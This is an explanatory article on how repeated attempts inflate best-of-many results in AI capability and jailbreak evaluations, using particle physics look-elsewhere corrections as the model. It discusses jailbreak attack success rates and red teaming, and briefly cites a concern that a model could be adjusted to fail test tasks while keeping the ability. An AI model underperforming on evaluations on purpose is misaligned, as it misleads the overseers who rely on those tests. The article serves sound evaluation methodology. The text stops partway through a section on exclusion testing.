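# Best-of-many results in AI evaluations: look-elsewhere corrections and the effective number of attempts

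## Best results out of many attempts: the basic problem

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or whether its safeguards hold. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers run evaluations to learn, for example, whether a model can write working software, or whether a user can get it to give instructions it is supposed to withhold. Evaluators usually try more than once, repeating the task, rewording the prompt and adding tools, and then often report the highest score or the single success. This is a best-of-many result, and readers need to know how many attempts the evaluators made.

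Particle physicists call a similar problem the look-elsewhere effect. A physicist hunting for a particle of unknown mass scans a range of masses and reports the largest excess of events. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) explain in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* that scanning many places makes it likely that at least one will look impressive by chance. The same problem arises when medical researchers search a clinical trial for a group of patients who benefited, or when geneticists test millions of variants for a link to a disease. Physicists respond by discounting the excess according to how widely they searched.

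Evaluators have good reasons to make many attempts. A model tested once, under default settings, may fail at a task it can do. Getting a model to show its abilities is called elicitation. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK government's AI Security Institute lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and generating several responses and keeping the best. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. According to the essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Meta once concluded from weak results that a model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, but when other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Allowing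 several attempts can also bring a test closer to real use, since users can often try again or pick the best of several outputs.

### One task, ninety attempts

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to write a program that must pass a set of hidden tests. The task is hard, and when the evaluator runs the model 90 times, only one of the programs passes.

Each of the 90 runs is an attempt. The configuration is the prompt, tools, model version and sampling settings, which the evaluator holds fixed across attempts. The sampling settings include how much randomness enters the model's choice of words, and that randomness is why one prompt can yield 90 different programs. The judge is whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded, which here is the hidden tests. On tasks without a mechanical check, the judge may be a person, or a second language model that grades answers against written criteria.

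Researchers who study jailbreaks, meaning ways of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse, report results in the same way. They usually give the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the judge counts as successful under a stated rule and number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this rate counts goals reached, although its name sounds like a count of attacks that worked. For example, suppose a model writes 90 programs for each of 50 tasks, and ten of the tasks end with exactly one passing program and the other 40 with none. Then 0.2% of the programs passed, but the success rate by task is 20%. Both figures are correct, but further attempts can raise the 20% without any change in how good a typical program is.

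*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) attributes a success rate jointly to the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the way the evaluator samples responses. The rate can therefore change when any of the last four changes, even if the model stays the same.

The effect of repetition follows from a short calculation. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so:

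chance of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.01, one attempt succeeds 1% of the time. Ninety attempts all fail with probability 0.99^90, or about 0.40, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60%. Adding 1% ninety times gives 90%, which is too high because it counts a series with two or three successes more than once. Evaluators often call the chance of at least one success "success within k attempts" and write it pass@k.

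| Independent attempts | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 90 | 9% | 60% | more than 99.9% |
| 400 | 33% | 98% | more than 99.9% |

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use the 90-attempt example in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* and also show the effect in an experiment. They put 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model. With one response per request, their strictest judge counted no successes. With 100 responses per request, it counted a success on half of the requests. An informal check by hand put the share at about 42%.

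Comparing success rates without accounting for the number of attempts can be misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study by Huang and colleagues that reported 89% success for one jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The newer method had 392 responses per request in which to find a success, while the older method had one. If each response had a 1% chance of success, 392 independent tries would produce at least one success 98% of the time. The older method may still be worse, but these two percentages don't show that it is.

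### The best of several scores

A best-of-many result can also be a score. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 different prompts, runs the model with each on the same 100 programming tasks, and reports the best prompt's score. Suppose also that the prompts are equally good, meaning that with any of them the model would solve 50% of an endless supply of similar tasks. The scores on these 100 tasks will still differ by chance. One prompt might score 46, another 53, and the luckiest 58, which is the score the evaluator reports.

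Each score is a fair estimate of what its prompt can do, but the highest of the 20 tends to be too high, because choosing the highest favours prompts that were lucky on these tasks. On 100 new tasks, the winning prompt would probably score closer to 50. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it is largest when many competitors of similar ability are compared on a small test. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examines public rankings of AI models and estimates that the winner's curse adds about 0.9 percentage points to the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks.

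A best score of 58 overstates how well even the prompt that produced it performs. Repeated attempts can lead to a different error. A program that passes on the 73rd attempt does work, and a reader would be wrong only to expect the same from a single attempt.

Both kinds of figure appear in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model of that name. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out the logic of software without its source code, the model solved 88.0% of tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. Because OpenAI gives both numbers, readers can see how much the extra attempts helped. A note under the result tables reads "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", where effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. Those scores are therefore the best of several configurations, and OpenAI does not state how many in the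 note. Luck probably adds little here, because there are usually few effort settings and more effort tends to bring a real gain. A maximum over dozens of near-equal prompts would deserve more suspicion.

### Null hypothesis, p-value and significance

To decide whether a result is surprising, we need to know what results to expect if the effect we are looking for is absent. The assumption that it is absent is called the null hypothesis. For the programming task, the null hypothesis might be that the model cannot solve it and that any pass is a mistake by the judge. Suppose the hidden tests are incomplete and pass 1% of wrong programs.

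The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. If the evaluator makes one attempt and it passes, the p-value is 0.01, which most researchers would take as evidence that the model has some ability. If the evaluator makes 90 attempts and at least one passes, the p-value is about 0.60, by the formula above with the judge's error rate in place of p. A useless model would get at least one pass more often than not, so a lone pass in 90 attempts is almost no evidence of ability. Physicists call the ratio of the two p-values, here about 60, the trial factor.

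Nguyen and colleagues make a similar calculation for a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses. If its mistakes are independent and the model fails all 50 tries at every request, the judge would still credit the model with a success on about 39.5% of requests. A model that solves the task once in a hundred attempts would have the same expected pass rate as one that never solves it but has a judge that errs once in a hundred, though reading the program that passed can show which case it is.

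Physicists usually restate a p-value as a significance, measured in standard deviations and written with the Greek letter σ (sigma). A standard deviation is the typical size of chance scatter around an average. A result has a significance of Zσ if its p-value equals the area under the normal distribution (the bell curve) more than Z standard deviations above the average. A p-value of 0.01 corresponds to about 2.3σ, and 0.00135 to 3σ. The usual threshold for announcing a discovery in particle physics is 5σ, a p-value of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 3.5 million.

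The same scale applies to the 20 prompts. If a prompt's true rate is 50%, its score on 100 tasks has a standard deviation of 5 points, so a score of 60 is 2σ above the average. A prompt chosen in advance would score 60 or higher about 2.8% of the time. If the 20 scores were independent, at least one would reach 60 about 44% of the time.

### How many separate chances?

All of these calculations depend on N, the number of separate chances a reported best result had. The raw count of attempts in the evaluator's records can be higher or lower than this number.

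The raw number of attempts is higher than the effective number when attempts are near-copies of one another. Two prompts that differ by a comma will mostly succeed or fail together, and 90 identical programs amount to one attempt. Even fresh attempts can add less than the same number of independent attempts would. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, solved 55.9% of the SRE-Bench tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. Four independent attempts, each with a 55.9% chance on every task, would have solved 96%. About 1.4 such attempts would have been enough to reach 68.7%, presumably because the model tended to fail again on tasks it had already failed.

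The raw count of attempts is too low when the evaluator made choices after seeing results. An evaluator might read the first batch of programs, rewrite the prompt, drop a few tasks that look broken and relax the rule for what counts as a pass, then report one run on 95 tasks. But different early results would have led to different choices, and each set of choices had its own chance of producing an impressive score. Five prompts, three effort settings and two scoring rules make 30 possible versions of a single reported score.

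Choices made in the analysis have the same effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a study that looks for an effect of AI on 12 outcomes in each of 4 subgroups. That makes 48 tests, and at the usual threshold of p = 0.05 we should expect two or three to be significant even if AI has no effect. A reader who sees all 48 can allow for this. The guidelines also describe a researcher who analyses the data in several ways and reports only the version that reached significance, so the reader doesn't know how many analyses to allow for.

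Evaluators can prevent much of this. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells them to record every setting they tried or discarded, and to adjust prompts and settings on practice tasks that are separate from those used for the final score. The network, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, ranks failure to separate the two sets among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. An evaluator who separates them can try 200 prompts on the practice tasks. If only the best prompt is then run on the final tasks, and only once, the reported score comes from a single attempt rather than the best of 200.

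## How particle physicists correct for searching in many places

Particle physicists ran into the best-of-many problem in the 1960s. Many of the particles they were looking for decayed too quickly to leave a track, so physicists had to infer them from their decay products. They used the energies and directions of those products to calculate the mass of whatever might have produced them, and plotted the results in a histogram, with one bar for each narrow range of masses. A new particle would appear as a bump above the smooth background of ordinary events, but chance could also produce one.

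Rosenfeld (1968), in *Are There Any Far-Out Mesons or Baryons?*, estimated how many misleading bumps physicists might notice each year. Laboratories were measuring about 2 million collisions a year, which yielded about 35 million calculated masses. A typical histogram held 2,500 masses, so physicists were plotting about 15,000 histograms a year. Each had around 40 bars, and a bump could be one, two or more bars wide. Rosenfeld could not say exactly how many misleading bumps a physicist might notice in one histogram, and used ten as a cautious estimate. That makes 150,000 a year, which the paper rounds down to "at least 100,000 potential bumps per year".

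A fluctuation of 4σ or more happens by chance about once in 32,000 tries. Physicists could therefore expect several 4σ bumps and hundreds of 3σ bumps every year, even if there were no new particles. The number of published claims for the exotic particles in the paper's title roughly matched this expectation. Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly 5σ. Experimenters could still publish a weaker bump, but only as a call to repeat the experiment. With twice the data, a real 3σ effect should grow to about 4.2σ, while a fluctuation would tend to fade.

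Physicists expect far fewer false alarms when they choose in advance where to look. For example, several teams had reported a particle called the kappa at one mass. Only about 400 histograms a year could show it, and each had a single bar at that mass, so Rosenfeld expected about one 3σ fluctuation a year at that mass.

Physicists also made bumps look more significant by choosing which events to keep after they had seen the bumps. According to Rosenfeld, "all it takes is a little enthusiasm" to turn a 2σ or 3σ fluctuation into a "4σ" or "5σ" one this way. Gerry Lynch, a colleague at Berkeley, wrote a program called GAME to test such bumps. Given a 4σ peak, it generated 100 artificial histograms from a smooth curve drawn through the data, treating the peak as chance, and hid the real histogram among them. Colleagues then looked through the pile and picked the most surprising histogram, which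 was often an artificial one. In the program's first use, which Grosso and colleagues retell from Luis Alvarez's Nobel lecture, the experimenter picked two artificial histograms as significant and dismissed all the others, including the real one.

With 100,000 places a year where a bump could appear, chance alone should produce a 5σ fluctuation about once in 35 years. The 5σ threshold thus served as a rough correction for the whole field when nobody could calculate the correction for a single search.

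### Local and global p-values

Particle physicists call the p-value at one mass fixed in advance the local p-value. The global p-value is the chance of an excess at least as large anywhere in the range they searched. The trial factor is the global p-value divided by the local one.

The best-known example is the discovery of the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider. The ATLAS detector team searched masses from 110 to 600 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). *Observation of a new particle* (2012) reports an excess near 126 GeV with a local significance of 5.9σ, a p-value of about 1.7 in a billion. The global significance was about 5.1σ, a p-value of about 1.7 in 10 million, so the trial factor was about 100.

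ATLAS also gave a global significance of 5.3σ for the range from 110 to 150 GeV, roughly the masses that earlier results had left open. That implies a trial factor of about 30. This range is twelve times narrower than the full search range, but its trial factor is only about three times smaller. Part of the reason is probably that detectors measure high masses less precisely, so the search could tell fewer masses apart in the upper part of the full range.

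*Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (CMS Collaboration, 2012) reported a local significance of 5.0σ from the collider's other large general-purpose detector. Grosso and colleagues put the trial factor at about 12 for masses from 110 to 145 GeV, which would lower the global significance to about 4.5σ. The result therefore reached the discovery threshold only before correction, but the two experiments found an excess at nearly the same mass, so each supported the other.

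Physicists still usually apply the 5σ threshold to the local significance, but Grosso and colleagues argue that they should apply it to the global significance when they claim a new particle. They point out that trial factors of several hundred are common and can reduce a local 5σ to a global 3σ or 4σ. Under their proposal, CMS would have needed about 5.5σ locally. The margin in the threshold would then cover only what physicists cannot easily calculate, such as the number of other searches under way. A search that only rules out a particle at a stated mass needs no correction.

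### Bonferroni and Šidák

The simplest corrections apply to a list of N tests. Let p be the smallest p-value among them. The Bonferroni correction multiplies it by the number of tests:

global p-value ≤ N × p

This holds however the tests are related, because the chance that at least one of several things happens can never exceed the sum of their separate chances. If the tests are independent, the Šidák correction gives the exact answer:

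global p-value = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This is the earlier formula for at least one success in N attempts, with a false alarm in place of a success. For the 20 equally good prompts, it turned a p-value of 2.8% into 44%, where Bonferroni would give 57%. The two corrections nearly agree when p is small. With 20 tests and a p-value of 0.01%, both give about 0.2%, and they differ by 0.0002 percentage points.

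A correction also makes real effects harder to find. Grosso and colleagues simulated a search for a particle in six decay channels, the different sets of particles it might decay into, and put a signal in three of them. When they accepted any channel with a p-value below 5%, at least one of the three empty channels passed in 15% of simulations. The Bonferroni correction lowered the p-value threshold for each channel to 0.83% and cut these false alarms to 2.5% of simulations. But it also cut detection of the weakest signal from 74% of simulations to 52%.

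Grosso and colleagues also tried the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged results. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5%/N, the next with twice that, and so on. It then flags every result up to the last one below its threshold. This found the weakest signal in 65% of simulations, but flagged at least one empty channel in 9%. They recommend it for screening, where a false alarm leads only to a follow-up study, and Bonferroni or Šidák for claims of discovery.

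Both Bonferroni and Šidák overcorrect when the tests tend to succeed or fail together, as near-identical prompts do. They also overcorrect in a scan over particle masses, because the test at one mass uses mostly the same events as the test at a slightly higher mass, so a fluctuation that raises one result nearly always raises the other.

### Counting upcrossings

One remedy is to do what GAME did, but on a much larger scale. Physicists can simulate many datasets that contain only background, run the full search on each, and count how often the largest excess is at least as large as the one in the real data. This gives the right answer however the results from different places are correlated. But Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, note that a 5σ result would take about 10 million simulations, and they offer a shortcut based on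 the work of the statistician R. B. Davies.

At each mass, physicists fit the data with and without a bump. The statistic q measures how much the bump improves the fit. In a search with one unknown signal strength, the square root of q is the local significance, so q = 9 means 3σ and q = 25 means 5σ. Plotted against mass, q forms a curve with random peaks and valleys. An upcrossing of a level c is a point where the curve rises past c.

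Davies asked how the highest peak could exceed c. Either the curve is already above c at the low end of the mass range, or it crosses c from below at least once. The chance that it starts above c is the local p-value. The chance of at least one upcrossing is no greater than the average number of upcrossings. Together these give the Davies bound:

global p-value ≤ local p-value + average number of upcrossings of c

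When c is high the bound is nearly exact, because a background-only curve very rarely crosses a high level twice.

Upcrossings of a high level are too rare to count in a few simulations. However, Davies had also worked out how their average number falls as the level rises. With one unknown signal strength, it falls in proportion to e^(−c/2). Gross and Vitells therefore count upcrossings at a low level, where there are plenty, and extrapolate:

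1. Simulate about 100 datasets that contain only background.
2. Scan each one as if it were the real data, and plot q against mass.
3. Count how often each curve rises through a low level, such as c₀ = 0.5, and take the average.
4. Multiply the average by e^(−(c − c₀)/2), where c is the height of the highest peak in the real data.
5. Add the local p-value to get the global p-value.

In their own example, the 100 simulated curves crossed the level 0.5 an average of 4.34 times. Extrapolating down to level zero means multiplying by e^0.25, or about 1.28, which gives 5.58 from the unrounded average. Gross and Vitells interpret this as the effective number of independent search regions. For large excesses, the trial factor then follows from a simple formula:

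trial factor ≈ 1 + 1.25 × effective regions × local significance

The 1.25 is the square root of π/2, and the significance is in units of σ. With 5.58 regions, the trial factor is about 22 for a 3σ excess and 36 for a 5σ excess. Gross and Vitells compared the extrapolated p-values with about a million simulations and found excellent agreement for large excesses.

The method depends on a smooth curve whose statistical behaviour is known, which machine learning searches often lack. AI evaluators who try differently worded prompts also lack such a curve, because prompts, unlike masses, do not lie in order along a line. They can still use a Bonferroni correction, or repeat the whole search many times in a setting where they know the effect is absent.

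### Points tested, effective regions and the trial factor

In one example, Grosso and colleagues simulate datasets of 100,000 events on a scale from 0 to 10, with a smoothly falling background, and search each for a bump of width 0.2 at 350 equally spaced points. In datasets without a particle, the curve crosses the level 0.5 an average of 4.6 times. One of these datasets has a peak of 2.1σ, which would have a p-value of about 2% at a place chosen in advance. Its global p-value, the probability that a scan of pure background produces a peak at least that high anywhere, is about 65%.

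Suppose the highest peak in a dataset has q = 10, which corresponds to a local significance of about 3.2σ and a local p-value of 0.00078. The expected number of upcrossings at that height is 4.6 × e^(−4.75), or about 0.040, and adding the local p-value gives a global p-value of about 0.041. The trial factor is therefore about 52. Grosso and colleagues counted such peaks directly in 300,000 simulations and found a trial factor of 50. A Bonferroni correction would multiply the local p-value by 350 and give a global p-value of 0.27, when the correct value is about 0.04.

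The number of points tested, 350, mostly reflects how finely the physicists chose to scan. With only 100 points, the trial factor in the simulations was 48, close to the 50 found with 350. Each point becomes nearly a separate test only when the points are further apart than the width of a typical peak. The Bonferroni correction is then accurate, and the upcrossing method gives a trial factor that is too high, by about a factor of two if physicists count upcrossings at the level 0.5.

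The effective number of regions is about 6 (4.6 × e^0.25), much smaller than 350. Gross and Vitells would count about 12, because their q also rises where there are too few events, whereas this search looks only for excesses. With 12 regions, the formula gives a trial factor of 1 + 1.25 × 12 × 3.2, or 49, close to the simulated value. Using 6 in the same formula would make the trial factor half as large as it should be, so the coefficient must be 2.5 instead of 1.25 when the count covers only excesses.

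The trial factor is larger than the number of regions, and it depends on how strong the excess is. Extrapolating from 4.6 upcrossings gives these values for the same search:

| Local significance | Local p-value | Global p-value | Trial factor | Global significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 0.00135 | 0.067 | 50 | 1.5σ |
| 4σ | 0.000032 | 0.0020 | 64 | 2.9σ |
| 5σ | 0.00000029 | 0.000022 | 78 | 4.1σ |

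The trial factor grows because the search chooses among regions and also shifts the bump within each one to wherever it fits best. This freedom acts like one more adjustable quantity in the fit, and the advantage it gives increases with the height of the peak. A list of N independent tests has no such freedom, so its trial factor stays close to N for any small p-value.

The loss in significance shrinks down the table, from 1.5σ to 0.9σ, even though the trial factor rises. Far out in the tail of the bell curve, a small step in σ changes the p-value a lot, so even a large trial factor lowers the significance of a strong result relatively little. ATLAS could therefore correct for a trial factor of about 100 and still report 5.1σ.

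### The width of the signal template

The size of the correction depends on the signal template, the shape of the bump that physicists fit to the data. The bump's width combines the natural spread in the particle's mass with the blurring added by the detector. When the natural spread is small, the blurring accounts for nearly all of the width.

The template's width determines how far apart two masses must be for their results to be nearly independent. For a bell-shaped template, Grosso and colleagues derive a correlation of e^(−d²/4) between the results at two masses d template widths apart. Neighbouring points in the 350-point scan are one-seventh of a width apart, so their results have a correlation of 0.995. The correlation falls to 0.78 at one width, 0.37 at two widths and 0.02 at four. Doubling the template width therefore halves the number of effective regions.

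The physicist Tommaso Dorigo gives a rule of thumb based on this on the CMS website: the trial factor is roughly the mass range divided by the width of the signal. If the factor is 100, a fluctuation with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring at a given place has about a 1 in 100 chance of occurring somewhere in the range, which is unremarkable. For the search with a range of 10 and a width of 0.2, the rule gives a factor of 50. This is about right at 3σ but a third too low at 5σ, because the rule ignores that the trial factor grows with significance.

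Two teams scanning the same data over the same range can need different corrections if one looks for narrow bumps and the other for wide ones. The background fluctuates equally for both, but a wide template averages over many neighbouring bars, so a narrow fluctuation hardly affects it. A template almost as wide as the whole range fits in practically only one position, so the trial factor approaches one.

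If physicists don't know the width, they must scan over widths as well as masses, which makes the correction larger. The narrowest templates add most of the extra chances of a false signal, so Grosso and colleagues advise choosing the smallest width on physical grounds, such as the detector's resolution, rather than for convenience. For searches with two or more unknowns, a later extension of the upcrossing method needs as few as 20 simulations. Its developers checked it against 200,000 simulations of a search for neutrino sources, where the unknowns were the source's two coordinates in the sky.

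### An estimate without simulations

Bayer and Seljak (2020), in *The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective*, estimate the trial factor from the observed peak alone. They start with someone who considers a signal equally likely to be anywhere in the range. After seeing the data, this person believes that any signal must lie within a narrow interval around the peak. The narrower this interval is compared with the range, the more places there were for a fluctuation to appear, and the larger the correction should be.

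The calculation needs the uncertainty in the signal's position, which follows from how sharply the peak curves at its top. For a search with one unknown position, Bayer and Seljak take:

trial factor ≈ range ÷ (2.5 × uncertainty in position)

Here 2.5 is the square root of 2π. If the data fix the position to within 0.08 on a scale of 10, the trial factor is about 50. A stronger excess fixes the position more precisely, which is another way to see why the trial factor grows with significance. To get the global p-value, Bayer and Seljak use a version of the Šidák correction for continuous ranges:

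global p-value ≈ 1 − e^(−trial factor × local p-value)

Unlike simple multiplication, this can never give a probability above one.

Grosso and colleagues tested the method on their simulated datasets. At q = 10, its average trial factor was 52, within 1% of the figure from upcrossings. Trial factors from individual datasets differed from the upcrossings figure by about 20% because the width of a single peak varies by chance, but at the discovery level this shifts the global significance by less than 0.1σ. In datasets without a particle, the method gave a global p-value below 5% about 5.1% of the time, close to the 5% expected of a valid test.

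The estimate requires a smooth, roughly bell-shaped peak and a resolution that stays similar across the range. A later variant counts the lower peaks in the same scan instead of using simulated background. This adds an uncertainty of 10% to 20% to the global p-value, and it works only if those peaks are chance fluctuations.

Bayer and Seljak also applied their method to the Planck satellite's measurements of the cosmic microwave background. They searched for a regular ripple of unknown frequency, which some theories of the early universe predict. The strongest candidate in the 2013 data had a local significance of almost 4σ, but its global p-value was 0.20, compared with 0.13 under an earlier correction method. When they repeated the search on data released in 2015, the global p-value was about 1.

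## Which claims need a discount and which do not

Physicists who report an excess are usually claiming only that a new particle may exist. Evaluators use best-of-many results to support at least five kinds of claim, and making many attempts does not affect them all in the same way.

| Claim | Example | Is a discount due? |
|---|---|---|
| A success is possible | The model wrote a program that works | No, once someone has checked the success |
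| Success occurs at a certain rate | The model solves the task in 1% of attempts | No, if the rate covers every attempt |
| One model, safeguard or method beats another | Model A scores higher than model B | Yes, if either score is the best of several |
| A score crosses a threshold | The best prompt solves 55% of the tasks | Yes for crossing it, no for staying below it |
| A capability is absent | The model cannot do the task | Not for many tries at one task, but yes for a long list of tasks |

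### A success is possible

An excess in particle physics can be pure chance. Ordinary collisions produce events that look just like those from a new particle, so physicists usually can't tell whether a new particle caused any particular event.

If one program in 90 passes the hidden tests, and a programmer then reads it, runs it on new inputs and finds it correct, the model has written a correct program, no matter how many attempts it made. That claim needs no discount, because the earlier p-value of 0.60 for a lone pass in 90 attempts depended on the chance that the tests had let a wrong program through, and the programmer has ruled that out.

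Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar distinction for red teaming, in which people attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. Some red teams only want an "existence proof", an example of bad behaviour that shows it can happen. Chouldechova and colleagues' criticisms of attack success rates apply mainly to studies that measure how often attacks succeed and compare the results.

A correct answer doesn't always show ability, however. A model guessing at random on a four-option question will almost certainly be right at least once in 90 attempts. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, warned in its 2024 elicitation guidelines that successes on very hard tasks may mean a lucky guess can score well. Its example was an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of the same task.

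When a model can succeed by guessing, the trial factor applies just as it does in physics. If the task is to find a hidden six-digit code, one random guess has a one in a million chance of being right, and 90 guesses have about a one in 11,000 chance of including the right code. The discount is large, but a correct code in 90 attempts is still strong evidence that the model did more than guess.

### Success occurs at a certain rate

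One success in 90 attempts is a rate of about 1.1%. This rate needs no discount, because the calculation already includes the 89 failures. A single success gives only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03% to 6%. The rate would need a discount if the evaluator had tried 20 prompts and reported only the rate for the best one.

The success rate matters because it determines the average cost of a success. At $2 per attempt, each success costs about $180 if the model succeeds once in 90 attempts, and $4 if it succeeds half the time. The user also has to find the program that works. The evaluator had hidden tests for this, but a user without them might have to inspect all 90 programs.

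Evaluators can also measure how much extra attempts help. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) does this for AI coding agents that build prediction models. It treats "try several times and keep the best" as a policy, choosing the best attempt on one set of data and scoring it on another. The score is the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Compared with a single attempt, three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081 and ten raised it by 0.0136. Most of the benefit came from avoiding unlucky runs. Because the final score comes from separate data, it measures the policy fairly, as long as readers know how many attempts the policy allows.

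### The case for reporting the maximum

Physicists discount heavily because they fear a false discovery more than a missed one. Grosso and colleagues explain that after a false discovery, the field may reorganise its work around a particle that does not exist. If physicists wrongly rule out a particle, someone can still find it later with more data. In tests for dangerous capabilities, a missed finding may be the worse error. A false alarm may delay a release or lead to unnecessary safeguards, but a missed capability may reach people who will use it to do harm.

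Attackers can also try many times. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a person who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and many people may be trying. An evaluator who finds one verified success in 1,000 attempts should therefore not dismiss it just because the search was long. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) likewise focuses on extreme cases, basing its forecasts on the prompts most likely to produce a behaviour rather than on the average prompt.

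METR gave three reasons in 2024 for measuring what a model could do after some further work, instead of testing it exactly as it is:

- Someone may modify the model. Its developer may release it openly, a thief may steal it, or employees may train it further.
- Even if nobody can retrain the model, it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompts and tools can achieve. Once a model is in wide use, many people may try.
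- A developer may have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while it keeps most of the underlying ability. Active elicitation makes this harder to get away with.

METR advised evaluators with several versions of a model or its tools to use the best-performing one. It also asked them to declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

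The AI Security Institute also warns that weak elicitation may lead evaluators to underestimate what skilled or malicious users could do. It says evaluators can use different levels of elicitation to represent attackers with different technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. It hopes that strong elicitation of today's models will help predict what future models can do.

Even when there are good reasons to search hard and report the maximum, readers still need the number of attempts to judge who could get the same result. Almost any user can make ten attempts, but only a well-funded group may be able to make 100,000 and check them automatically.

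The argument also applies only to real successes. An attacker who tries 1,000 times benefits from a true success rate of one in 1,000, but a prompt that scored well only by luck is of no use to anyone.

### One model, safeguard or method beats another

Suppose one developer tests 20 versions of a model and submits the best, while a rival submits the only version it tested. If all 21 are equally good and their scores are independent, the first developer has a 20 in 21 chance of scoring higher. If both had chosen from 20 versions, the advantage would roughly cancel out, provided their scores varied by similar amounts. The same problem arises when researchers compare jailbreak methods that were given different numbers of attempts.

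Small leads are especially vulnerable to the winner's curse. Xu and colleagues report that the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 percentage points. Seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points, their estimate of the winner's curse. They place 13 of the 173 models in a leading group that the test cannot rank.

Readers often don't know how many versions a developer tried, so Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden variants it would take to cast doubt on a published lead. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, they report that Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on one platform before releasing the best.

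For example, the top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, led a rival by 2.61σ, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.45%. With a Bonferroni correction, that lead remains significant at the 5% level if the developer tried up to 11 variants, but not if it tried 27. A lead of 3.01σ on the second version of the leaderboard would remain significant with 27 variants, with a corrected p-value of about 3.5%.

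Few leads are large enough for the correction to matter. Yang and Chen examined 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers on the first version, and only three were significant even before correction. The median lead was 0.17σ. Ordinary chance is enough to explain a lead that small, though hidden variants can make it even less convincing. *Identical Runs, Different Results* notes that measuring a small difference properly takes many runs. A few runs may still be enough to find one good result.

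### A score crosses a threshold

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards if a model can solve 55% of a certain kind of task. An evaluator tries each of the 20 prompts from the earlier example on 100 tasks. Every prompt has a true success rate of 50%, so one chosen in advance would score 55 or more about 18% of the time. If the 20 scores were independent, the best would reach 55 about 98% of the time.

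Choosing the best score can only raise the reported figure, so a claim that the model crossed a threshold needs a discount. No discount is needed if even the best of 20 prompts stayed below the threshold, though readers should ask whether the prompts were good enough and different enough from one another.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two questions about a search for the best configuration. One is which configuration scored highest on the tasks used in the search. The other is how well someone would do on new tasks by running the same search and using its winner. A safety threshold usually concerns new tasks, because attackers won't limit themselves to the tasks in the test. In the paper's experiments on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, allowing for the search could change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better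 than the default.

The size of the discount also depends on what else the evaluator would have counted as crossing the threshold. *On hypothesis testing, trials factor, hypertests and the BumpHunter* (2011) argues that a physicist's trials are the different tests that might have produced a discovery, not the bars in a histogram, and suggests the name "look in different ways effect". An evaluator who uses one prompt on four sets of hacking tasks, any of which could trigger the safeguards, has four chances of a false alarm.

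A developer may reasonably decide to act before the evidence is strong. Grosso and colleagues similarly recommend that physicists running broad searches for anything unusual follow up any anomaly with a global significance above 3σ, but claim a discovery only if a separate analysis of fresh data reaches 5σ. If crossing a safety threshold leads only to more tests, a false alarm does little harm and a lenient standard makes sense. A public claim that a model has a dangerous capability needs stronger evidence.

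### Why physicists do not correct exclusions

Physicists also use their data to rule out particles, usually at the 95% confidence level (equivalent to 1.645σ). They do not correct these exclusions for the number of masses they examine.

The reason is that the null hypothesis is reversed. When physicists search for a new particle, their null hypothesis is that no particle exists. To exclude a particle at a given mass, they test the hypothesis that it does exist there and reject it if they see too few events.

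Lockhart (2010), in *Note on Look Elsewhere Effect in Exclusion Testing*, starts with two possible masses for the Higgs boson. At each mass, the test wrongly excludes a real particle with probability α, for example 5%. There are three possibilities:

- If the particle does not exist, excluding either mass is correct, so the chance of a false exclusion is zero.
- If it exists at the first mass, only the test at the first mass can lead to a false exclusion, which happens with probability α. Excluding the second mass is correct.
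- If it exists at the second mass, the same reasoning applies the other way round.

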